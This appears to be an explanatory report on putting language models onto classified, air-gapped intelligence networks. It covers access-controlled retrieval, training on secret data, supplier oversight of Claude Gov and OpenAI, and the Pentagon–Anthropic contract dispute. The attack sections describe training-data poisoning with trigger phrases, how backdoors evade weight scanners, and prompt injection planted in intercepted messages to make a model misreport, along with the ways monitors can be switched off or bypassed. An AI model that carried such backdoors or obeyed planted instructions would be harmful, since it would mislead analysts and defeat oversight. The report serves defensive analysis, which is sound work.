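A system that filters after searching can compensate by fetching more documents than it needs. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), which deals with databases that hide some documents from search, shows that a system fetching α times as many documents as it needs falls short exactly when the hidden share exceeds 1 − 1/α. If 94% are hidden, the system has to fetch 334 reports to end up with 20 (α ≈ 16.7). But the hidden share varies from question to question. It might reach 97% when the analyst asks about something close to another compartment's work, and the system then has to fetch 667. The analyst cannot tell from a short list whether the agency has little on the subject or the filter removed most of it.

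Filtering first has a drawback too. If an agency builds a separate index for each group of users, it has to store a passage shared by ten groups ten times. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) notes this duplication and recommends separate indexes for people who may see a small part of the data, and a single index with a filter for those who may see most of it. The analyst with access to 6% clearly needs a separate index, or at least a filter inside the search.

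### What tests of these systems have found

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of experiments on protecting retrieval systems, concludes that late checks are far riskier than early ones. In one experiment, a database that checked the user's rights to each row cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to none in 1,000 queries.

This result is weaker than it sounds. If the 0.2% also came from 1,000 queries, the leaks fell from two to zero, which could be luck. Even a true leak rate of 0.3% would produce no leaks in 1,000 queries about one time in twenty. At that rate, an agency that handled 10,000 queries a day would have about 30 leaks a day. The better reason to trust the design is that the search never touches forbidden rows, so it can't leak anything from them.

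Filters that judge secrecy from the wording of a question do worse. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that the share of confidential company material caught by one type of filter dropped to 74.35% when users left out the project's name. People often leave out names, and someone trying to extract secrets would do so on purpose.

A system can also appear to protect secrets because it fails to find them. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether AI memory assistants would withhold their owner's protected facts from people who should not have them. When the assistants did not reveal a fact, it was because they lacked it, not because they had applied a permission. One system searched by keywords, and its top ten results omitted the record with the protected fact for 76.7% of the questions. Better search would have made that system leak more. An agency that tests for leaks should therefore ask each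 question twice, once as someone allowed to know the answer and once as someone who is not. If the system cannot give the right answer to the first person, its failure to give it to the second is little evidence that it enforces permissions.

Some researchers want the model itself to apply the permissions. In an example from *Permit* (2026), a model adjusted to do this gave only a generic reply when a user with the lowest permission asked for a patient's name, address and ID number. This might be useful as a second barrier, but if it were the only one, secrecy would depend on the model behaving correctly every time. Secrecy does not depend on the model if the database withholds the record.

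### What remains hard

The access rule applies to each document separately, but facts that are harmless on their own can be secret when combined. Landwehr gives the example of a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon", which might each be unclassified but might be top secret together. President Obama's order on classified information recognises such collections, but there is no formula for finding them. The high water mark is therefore only a minimum, and an answer may need a higher label than anything the model read.

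In 1981, Landwehr worried that a single database query could combine sources in ways that would be infeasible by hand. A language model also writes out the connection between them. Suppose the analyst's model retrieves a fuel order, a notice cancelling shore leave and a request for a tugboat, all with low classifications, and answers in one sentence with the date an allied submarine will sail. An agency can write rules for combinations it already knows are dangerous and have a person review answers before they leave the system, but neither measure will catch every new combination.

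Wrong labels cause a more ordinary kind of leak. Suppose that 1% of the 940,000 forbidden reports in the example are wrongly labelled as open to the analyst. That adds 9,400 reports to the 60,000 permitted ones, so about one in seven of the reports the analyst can search should be closed, even though the filter works perfectly. *Protection Is Not One Event* covers experiments in which some retrieval defences remained vulnerable when researchers corrupted 5% to 10% of the labels at random. Before language models, a badly labelled report might have sat unread for years, but a search by meaning brings it up as soon as somebody asks a related question.

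Stored answers and logs need protection too. To save time, many systems keep a cache of recent answers to reuse when somebody repeats a question. If a colleague with access to the AGENT compartment asks about a captain, and the analyst, who lacks that access, then asks the same question, the analyst could receive the colleague's answer from a shared cache. The system must therefore check the stored answer's label against each new reader's access. Logs hold whole prompts, including the secret passages that the software pasted in, so a technician who reads them to fix a fault may see more than any single analyst. Agencies cannot delete all logs, because investigators need them to trace leaks.

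The index can also leak secrets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that attackers can recover the approximate content of a passage from its vector, and can sometimes tell whether the index contains a given document. Restricting access to the original text does not protect the vectors, so they need their own access controls. According to *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026), some newer designs build the access policy into the vectors by transforming them differently for each group, which lets several groups share one index.

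Even a perfect filter leaves some decisions to people. The rule checks formal compartments, but an analyst with access to the right compartment still needs a reason to read a particular file. Landwehr notes that cleared people traditionally judged this themselves when they passed on documents, and that a computer can let someone browse everything at their level unobserved. Some documents are also marked as needing the originator's approval before anyone passes them on. A retrieval system would have to leave these out or get approval in advance.

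A strict filter can also hide the one connection that an analyst needs. For example, an analyst might see that a submarine has taken on unusual stores, while an agent's report in another compartment says that the crew has trained for a new kind of mission. The model cannot give both facts to someone cleared for only one compartment. An agency could run searches across compartments for a few people cleared for both, and let them decide whom to tell. Even telling an analyst that a related report exists can reveal that the agency has a source. Compartments hid connections long before language models, but an analyst who gets a fluent answer with twenty citations may be less likely to suspect that something is missing.

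### Whether to train on secrets anyway

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, only company staff with security clearances would get access, and officials would first test the models on unclassified material. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* linked the plan to Defense Secretary Hegseth's aim of an "AI-first" force.

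The Pentagon's plan would deliberately put secret material, such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, into a model's weights. Microsoft and Scale AI had already brought fine-tuning to classified networks, so The Decoder was probably too sweeping when it wrote that models had previously been allowed to read classified data but not to learn from it. Neither company, however, has shown that a customer put secret reports into a model's weights.

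Israel's military has reportedly gone further by training a large language model on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations, including phone calls and text messages. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, published in March 2025 from an investigation with the Guardian and Local Call, attributed the project to Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit. According to the Guardian's report, which appeared in the Irish Examiner as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, a former military intelligence technologist who claimed to have overseen the project had partly revealed it in a public talk. The model was meant to understand Palestinian and Lebanese dialects and answer questions about the people the unit monitors, according to the Jerusalem Post.

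The Israeli project illustrates the best argument for such training. Retrieval can give a model a transcript, but it does little to teach the model a dialect. A model that learned Arabic mainly from written text may misread slang in every transcript it is given. The same applies to an agency's abbreviations, report formats and technical jargon. Training might also teach the model patterns spread thinly over thousands of reports, which no selection of 20 passages would show. MIT Technology Review reported that training on classified data was expected to make models more accurate and effective, but the Pentagon has not published a comparison with retrieval.

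The access rule and the evidence on memorisation both count against this plan. An agency that learns that a report endangers a source can delete it from a database, but has no dependable way to delete it from a model's weights. *Hubble* found that models can forget sensitive text that they stop seeing during training. This is useful for planning the order of the data, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will forget any particular name. Anyone who stole the weights would also get whatever the model had memorised from every compartment. The plan would also bring company staff closer to the secrets than they are when a company only hands over a finished model.

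The people in the recordings face different dangers. They did not agree to have their conversations used, and a model that memorises rare personal details could repeat them to anyone in the unit. It could also attach a detail to the wrong person, and that mistake may lead to an arrest.

Training is most justified for skills such as understanding a dialect, and least justified for facts, which retrieval can supply with a source and a label. An agency could fine-tune a model on material from a single compartment, let only holders of that compartment use it, and leave the facts in the database. Training methods may reduce the remaining risk of memorisation. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained two models on separate halves of the data and penalised the first whenever it gave a word a much higher probability than the second did. On student essays and clinical cases, this brought memorisation close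 to the level of a model that had never seen the records, with little loss of performance. Their largest model had 8 billion weights, while the largest models an agency might install have a trillion. Before letting people outside the compartment use such a model, an official would have to decide how much memorisation is acceptable when one leaked name could get a human source killed.

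## Which attacks does an air gap leave open?

An air gap blocks remote access from the internet. A thief abroad cannot use an analyst's stolen password, because no outside connection leads to the login page. The gap also keeps an analyst from sending a secret report to the model's supplier by mistake. If malicious code gets in, it has trouble sending data back to whoever wrote it.

Staff carry the weights, the software and every update into an air-gapped system. Collectors bring in the foreign messages that the model reads, and thousands of people with clearances log in each morning. An attacker can use any of these routes without a network connection from outside.

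### Weights altered before delivery

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. An attacker can create one by changing a model's weights or by slipping doctored documents into its training text (poisoning). Much of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

An intelligence agency might itself bring the trigger onto its isolated network. If a foreign navy knew that a certain phrase made the model leave a submarine out of its summaries, the navy could put that phrase in its own radio traffic and wait for the agency to collect it.

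Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters instead. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text, each containing ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

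At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Any analyst would notice gibberish, and a model with 13 billion weights is far smaller than an agency's model, which might have a trillion. But Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. This result is a concern for agencies that fine-tune models, because outside contractors often supply the fine-tuning data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, but too unevenly for an agency to rely on.

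### Searching a model for backdoors

An agency that has the weights can look for a backdoor before it installs the model. To test how well this works, Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen* (2026). They assumed that the searcher has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model for comparison, which is roughly the position of an agency that downloads a model.

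The most successful method added a candidate string to about 150 prompts, counted how often the bad behaviour appeared, and moved on to the next candidate. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, while three more elaborate methods never did. However, the researchers' list of some 24,000 candidates always included the real trigger, and they put it in the position used during training. A real searcher would have neither advantage. Testing every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would take 15 million prompts, which a well-equipped agency could manage, but testing every pair of tokens would take 1.5 trillion.

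Some backdoors have no trigger phrase. One kind in the *ToxScreen* collection makes the model always write negatively about one famous person. A version aimed at intelligence work might always play down one general's intentions. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. However, they noticed that some poisoned models also became easy to prompt into breaking their safety rules in general, which an agency could treat as a warning sign.

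Microsoft's scanner relies on models memorising their poisoned training examples. It gets a model to repeat those examples and looks for strings that recur. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That clean sample is so small that a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still flag none of the 13 about one time in eighteen.

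The scanner's approach also works badly when the trigger is a theme. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts the researchers sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

Attackers can also adapt to a published detection method. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, read part of the trigger phrase from the weights, without running the model, for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar then built backdoors as an attacker who knew the method would. The method found 0 of these 16 backdoors, and they worked as well as the ordinary ones.

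Another approach is to monitor the model's internal calculations while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes detectors that ranked a model about to misbehave above one behaving normally more than 99% of the time, in some cases without any knowledge of the trigger. Researchers made those models for the experiment, so the figure may not hold for a backdoor that a foreign service has carefully hidden. The agency also needs access to the model's internals, which it may not have if a contractor hosts a closed model.

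The agency could also give the same reports to models from two suppliers and have an analyst look into any disagreement. This would expose a backdoor that only one model has, but not one that both models learned from the same poisoned web pages.

### Instructions hidden in collected text

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides text in a document and the model mistakes that text for an instruction. This works because the model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights or the training data, only a way to get the model to read something. This is easy to do to an intelligence agency, which reads its adversaries' messages as part of its work.

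Suppose a foreign navy suspects that an agency collects its radio traffic. The navy adds a sentence to a routine supply message, addressed to any program that summarises the message, claiming that a certain submarine is still in port. Overnight, an agency analyst's model processes sixty reports, including this message, and its summary lists the submarine as in port.

Isolation does limit the damage. Attackers often try to make an ordinary assistant send private data to an outside address, and an isolated model cannot do this. An attack can still make it write a false summary or leave out a report. If the model is an agent with tools, it might also alter a file or copy one to a folder that more people can read. The navy cannot see whether its sentence worked, which makes the sentence hard to improve. But if the agency uses a model with downloadable weights, the navy can test the sentence on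 its own copy.

Defences have done poorly against attackers who can practise against them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried to get past 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates close to zero. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, because language models do not separate instructions from data.

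Newer models probably resist better, since suppliers train them on such attacks, but an attacker can make up for a low success rate by planting many instructions. If one hidden instruction in a hundred works and the navy plants a hundred, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

Filters that scan text before the model reads it mostly catch the kinds of attack they were designed to catch. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested several on prompts containing backdoor triggers, using models that handle both text and images. Two filters meant to detect injected instructions flagged almost none of the triggers. A filter for gibberish caught 70% of the triggers that used lookalike letters, but only 4% to 6% of those made by inserting words.

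It is safer to assume that some hostile text will get through and to limit what the model can do if it follows that text. The agency can apply its access rules before the model reads anything, and prevent the model from changing files while it reads foreign material. It can also have the model summarise each report separately, so that a hostile message in one report cannot affect the other fifty-nine summaries. Something still has to combine the summaries, though, and one of them may contain a hidden instruction.

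Checking the original reports gives only limited protection. An analyst who opens the originals behind the four entries that seem to matter will catch errors in those four, but will miss a report that the model wrongly dismissed. If the analyst also opens five of the other 56 at random, the chance of picking that report is about 9%. Opening many more would use up the time that the model was supposed to save.

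### People who already have access

Jack Teixeira, a technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, took secrets from a classified network and posted them on the chat service Discord. The air gap did not stop him because he already had access to the network. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024. An Air Force inquiry found that colleagues had noticed him looking at intelligence he did not need, and that some supervisors had not reported all they knew.

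Teixeira had to find the documents himself, and a language model would make that much faster. An analyst who is allowed to read 60,000 reports and reads 40 a day would need 1,500 working days, or about six years, to read them all. A model that retrieves passages from 20 reports per question can draw on up to 6,000 reports in 300 questions, which a determined person could ask in a day. An insider also would not need to know which files to open, because the model can search by meaning.

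However, a typed question gives investigators better evidence than an opened file, because it shows what the person wanted to know. An agency can compare questions with each person's work and investigate those that don't fit, but most of the alerts will concern honest people. Suppose 10,000 people use the system and five of them are stealing secrets. A detector that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1% of the others produces about 104 alerts, of which 100 are false. Investigators may stop taking the alerts seriously, much as Teixeira's supervisors failed to act on what they knew.

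Limiting the number of questions a user can ask slows a thief down. With a cap of 100 a day, the insider in the example could reach at most 2,000 reports daily. A patient insider can still stay below any cap. Honest analysts are most likely to hit it during a crisis, so a supervisor must be able to raise it quickly. Agents weaken this control further, because one agent may run thousands of searches for a legitimate task, which makes a high search count weak evidence of theft by the person who started it.

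An agency can also require a second person to approve especially dangerous actions, such as exporting many files at once or changing who may read a compartment. Technicians often have broad access to keep systems running, so the logs should go to a separate machine that they cannot alter. Approval works best when requests are rare, because someone who receives fifty a day will start approving them unread. No approval rule prevents an insider from photographing the screen or remembering a name.

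### Moving files in and out

Someone can carry malicious code across an air gap on a flash drive. This happened in 2008, when an infected drive in a military laptop in the Middle East spread malicious code to American networks, including classified ones. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, disclosed the breach in 2010.

One-way links keep malicious code from sending data back the way it came in, but they don't block harmful files from entering, so files have to be inspected first. A well-designed system checks that a file has the format it appears to have, rebuilds it as a plain version without hidden code, and rejects anything it can't interpret.

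Inspection works well against programs hidden in documents but poorly against prompt injection, because the hostile part is an ordinary sentence. The agency can't simply delete suspicious sentences from an intercepted message, since they may be the intelligence it wanted. Inspection also does little against a backdoor in a model's weights, because each weight is a valid number and no single one looks malicious.

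Some information has to leave the network too, such as warnings to troops or reports for allies. Filters on outgoing files can check classification markings and search for forbidden words. They will miss a summary whose facts reveal a secret only in combination, so a person who knows the subject has to read outgoing summaries. That person becomes a bottleneck if the model produces far more reports than analysts used to write.

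Installing updates quickly closes known flaws sooner but may break an agency's own systems. In November 2026 the National Security Agency's classified network, NSANet, went down. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say*, reported no immediate sign of a cyberattack and a possible link to a series of software upgrades. The director of national intelligence attributed the failure to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). An analyst whose files and model are on the same isolated network loses access to both during such an outage.

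### Theft of the model

A rival that stole the weights of a closed model could use it without paying for its training, remove its safeguards and rehearse attacks on the agency's copy. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers who make a modest effort against many targets.
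- Level 3: criminal gangs and insiders.
- Level 4: routine operations by the most capable state hacking services.
- Level 5: the operations to which those services give top priority.

A classified network has to plan for Level 5 because its expected attackers are foreign intelligence services. The RAND team recommended keeping few copies of the weights, giving few people access to them, and encrypting them even while processors use them.

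A large model takes a long time to steal over a network that limits outgoing data. If an agency lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave its network, a thief would need 100 days to send out a 1,000-gigabyte model, which gives the agency time to notice. But a portable disk can hold the whole model, so guards and locked ports matter as much as network limits.

An air gap around the agency's machines protects only the agency's copy of the model weights. The supplier keeps the same weights on its own computers, and a thief will target whichever copy is less secure. But if the agency fine-tunes the model on secret documents, its own copy becomes the more valuable one to steal. If the original weights are publicly available, their theft does the agency little harm, because its adversaries can already download them.

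Attackers who can get an account may not need the model's weights. The Hacker News (2026) describes a report that an unauthorised group claimed to have accessed Anthropic's Mythos model within hours of its limited preview. The article treats the claim as unconfirmed. Such access would let a group use the model, but the supplier could still monitor that use or cut it off.

### The Mythos test

Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on June 11, 2026, that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. Warner was speaking at the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), a hearing on innovation and affordability. Nobody testified for the NSA or Anthropic; the four witnesses came from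 a technology trade association and three research institutes. Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of advanced models before release, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

After the *Economist* quoted Warner, some social media users took his remark to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, replied that readers should not take the quotation literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". A US official told Joshi that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The official described the work as red-teaming of internal networks, in which authorised testers attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

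Finley (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reported a more modest version of the result. An official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. This account comes from one unnamed official, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, and Warner's was second-hand, so neither establishes what happened.

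The agencies had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that gives selected organisations early use of the model to find and fix flaws. Public reports leave out what the testers gave the model to start with. It might have been ordinary user accounts, administrators' passwords or the systems' source code, and each would make for a very different test. It is also unclear how many systems "almost all" covered.

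In IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), security specialist Jake Williams said that classified networks offer very little to attack because "you first have to get on the network". Adrian Sanabria, another specialist, said he had seen considerable evidence that Mythos needs an expert to direct it before it finds serious flaws. Anthropic, however, says that the model can enable non-experts to create sophisticated attacks, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*.

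Williams is right that the test did not defeat an air gap, since the agencies ran the model against their own systems. But an insider is already on the network, and so is malicious code that arrives in an update. If the official's account is correct, either might find plenty of flaws. Agencies have often left old systems unpatched because they assumed outsiders couldn't reach them, and a tool that finds flaws in hours makes this riskier. Aaron Turner, another specialist quoted by IANS, suggested dividing classified networks into smaller parts and isolating the systems that are hard to update most strictly.

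Keeping Mythos away from attackers would not remove the danger either. Finley reported that more than 100 security experts and executives signed a letter calling the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many signatories regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits.

Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws before attackers do. By August 2026 the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks, according to New York Times reporting cited in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The agency went without the newest version for part of the summer, when a dispute over export controls cut off access for some of its staff.

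| Danger | Defence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the weights | Scan the weights, monitor the model's internal calculations, compare two suppliers' models | Scanners miss themes and attackers who adapt; both suppliers may have used the same poisoned text |
| Prompt injection in collected documents | Limit the model's tools, summarise reports separately, check originals | No filter catches everything; analysts rarely open the reports that the model dismissed |
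| Insider with a clearance | Log questions, cap their number, require a second person's approval | Most alerts are false; a patient insider stays under the cap |
| Harmful files and leaks during transfers | One-way links, rebuilding of files, human review of outgoing text | Hostile sentences look like ordinary text; reviewers have limited time |
| Theft of the weights | Few copies, encryption, limits on outgoing data, physical guards | The supplier has a copy too; a portable disk can hold the whole model |
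| Software flaws inside the network | Red-teaming with AI, faster patching, smaller separate networks | Old systems are hard to update; hurried patches can cause outages |

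## What can the company that built the model see or stop?

The company that makes an ordinary chatbot can scan conversations for misuse and for mistakes that recur across many users. It can also block an answer, close an account or correct the next version. An isolated network removes most of these options. Agencies use one partly to stop the supplier from reading what analysts type, so the supplier can't tell whether someone is using its model for illegal surveillance or whether the model keeps confusing two submarines with similar names.

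Anthropic handled this problem mainly through its contract, while OpenAI says that it also controls software and places staff inside the classified system. The Pentagon banned Anthropic's products after a dispute over the contract, and the resulting lawsuits produced much of the public evidence about what a supplier can and cannot do.

### What Anthropic could see of Claude Gov

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic trains the model to follow certain values. Software around the model detects harmful activity and can sometimes interrupt it. Customers also agree by contract to a usage policy that prohibits certain uses of the model.

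Claude Gov has a much weaker version of the software layer. Its monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything or change the model's behaviour. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, so the monitor is useful only if someone on the government's side reads its output.

The usage policy for the Defense Department was also looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. The District Court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two bans and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The company would therefore learn of a violation only if somebody reported it.

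Something like this may have happened in January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic submitted media reports in court that described it raising concerns with Palantir, a contractor whose software included Claude, about Claude's role in the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, wrote that such questions made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. The District Court could not tell from the government's file whether the executive who asked was worried about Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the department before the ban that the company did not object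 to that use.

Isolation also hides ordinary faults from the supplier. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the argument over usage limits, government customers had only praised Claude's performance. This is weak evidence that the model worked well, because Anthropic hears about a mistake only if a user notices and reports it. An analyst might not notice, for example, that a summary names the wrong submarine.

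The company can still limit what a model does on an air-gapped network by training it to refuse certain tasks, because the effects of that training are part of the weights. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how Anthropic trains Claude to refuse tasks such as making biological or nuclear weapons and to follow a written set of principles. The court added that such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. The best-known instance, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial model. Anthropic has to set these limits before it delivers the model.

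### What OpenAI says it controls

On February 28, 2026, a day after the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's removal, OpenAI described its own deal for classified networks in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department). OpenAI criticises other AI companies for relying mainly on usage policies, and claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work. It names three uses that it will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

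The company lists these safeguards:

- OpenAI provides the model only through a cloud, and does not install it on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field or on a weapon.
- It runs a safety stack, the filters and monitors around the model, and keeps full discretion over it.
- It runs and updates classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and suspicious, to check that nobody crosses its red lines.
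- Its engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".
- It can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

The contract lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes". It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After further talks, OpenAI added wording on March 2 that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys from companies. The word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that officials describe as a by-product of foreign intelligence work.

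OpenAI also says that the contract holds the government to today's surveillance and weapons rules even if officials later relax them. This is plausible for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, because the published text cites it by date. It is less clear for the passages that refer only to "applicable" law and directives, since a future government could argue that "applicable" means whatever is in force at the time.

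This agreement does not yet affect many intelligence analysts. The department confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under it and would need a new one. Intelligence agencies can already get OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, which Microsoft promises OpenAI cannot access. OpenAI may therefore supervise its models closely on one classified network but not at all on another.

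| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company read prompts? | No | Unclear; cleared staff are "in the loop" |
| Who monitors use? | A monitor scores prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores | OpenAI runs classifiers and updates them |
| What can block a request? | Refusals trained in before delivery | Trained refusals and, presumably, filters in the safety stack |
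| Can the company cut off the model? | Not once it has delivered it | It can end the contract |
| What does the contract forbid? | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Uses that break listed laws and policies, and intentional domestic surveillance |

### Can OpenAI's safeguards work behind an air gap?

OpenAI's announcement does not explain how its safeguards would operate on a network that its headquarters cannot reach. Some, such as classifiers, could work there without much trouble. A classifier is a small program that runs beside the model, scores each prompt or answer, and blocks any that score above a threshold. It needs no internet connection, so OpenAI could install one in an isolated cloud. But whoever administers the machines could, in principle, switch the classifier off or send prompts straight to the model. OpenAI would need its own cleared staff, or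 an honest cloud operator, to make sure nobody did.

Updating a classifier is harder. On a public service, a company can block a new kind of misuse the day it notices it, but on a classified network, staff have to bring each update in as a file and test it first. OpenAI also needs examples of misuse to know what to change, and the most important examples are secret. Cleared employees could build the update inside the network, or colleagues outside could work from invented examples, which may not resemble the real ones.

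The hardest job is what OpenAI calls independently verifying that nobody crosses its red lines. Illegal surveillance is harder for a classifier to recognise than a request for a nerve agent recipe, which contains suspicious words. Suppose the analyst who follows a foreign navy asks the model to list everyone who telephoned a certain shipping agent last month. This is routine if the callers are foreign sailors. If they are Americans, it may be illegal, depending on who approved the collection and why, but the prompt may contain only phone numbers.

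A person would have to investigate each alert, and access is a bigger obstacle than the workload. If 10,000 users each send 30 prompts a day and the classifier flags one in a thousand, there would be 300 alerts a day, which about six full-time reviewers could handle at ten minutes each. But a reviewer from OpenAI needs access to the compartment that each alert concerns, and the government decides who gets it. If OpenAI's staff have access to a third of the compartments, and alerts are spread evenly across all compartments, the company never sees 200 of the 300.

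A cleared employee who discovers misuse cannot describe it to colleagues without clearances, to OpenAI's customers or to the press. The company might end the contract but be unable to explain why publicly. The phrase "in the loop" also leaves unclear whether the safety researchers can stop anything or only give advice.

OpenAI argues that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need to run a model on board. This is true of a drone that must keep choosing targets after an enemy jams its radio. It is less convincing for a weapon with a working link to a data centre, because a model there could pick the target and send its coordinates. A delay of a few seconds would rule out some uses, such as shooting down a missile, but not a strike on a parked vehicle.

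Amodei was much harsher about the deal. According to an article in The Information that the District Court described, he told his staff in a February 27 memo that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement was "safety theater". He also called much of what OpenAI and the department were saying publicly "straight up lies". Amodei had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to a rival, and he wrote the memo before OpenAI published the contract wording or negotiated the March additions.

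OpenAI said it signed because the military needs strong models against adversaries who are adopting AI, and because somebody had to calm relations between the government and the AI companies. It says it held back from classified work until its safeguards were ready. It also asked the department to offer every company the same terms, and told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk.

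Filters can block plainly forbidden requests on an isolated network as well as anywhere else, so calling them "theater" seems too strong. The word fits independent verification better, because the department can grant or withdraw the access that verification depends on. OpenAI has better tools on paper than Anthropic had, but a contract and a list of safeguards cannot show how often those tools catch anything.

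### From "any lawful use" to a ban

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

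Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The District Court later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

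Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter that Anthropic received on March 4 was narrower, excluding its products from the department's national security systems. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter affected only their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. On the morning of March 4, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement on contract wording.

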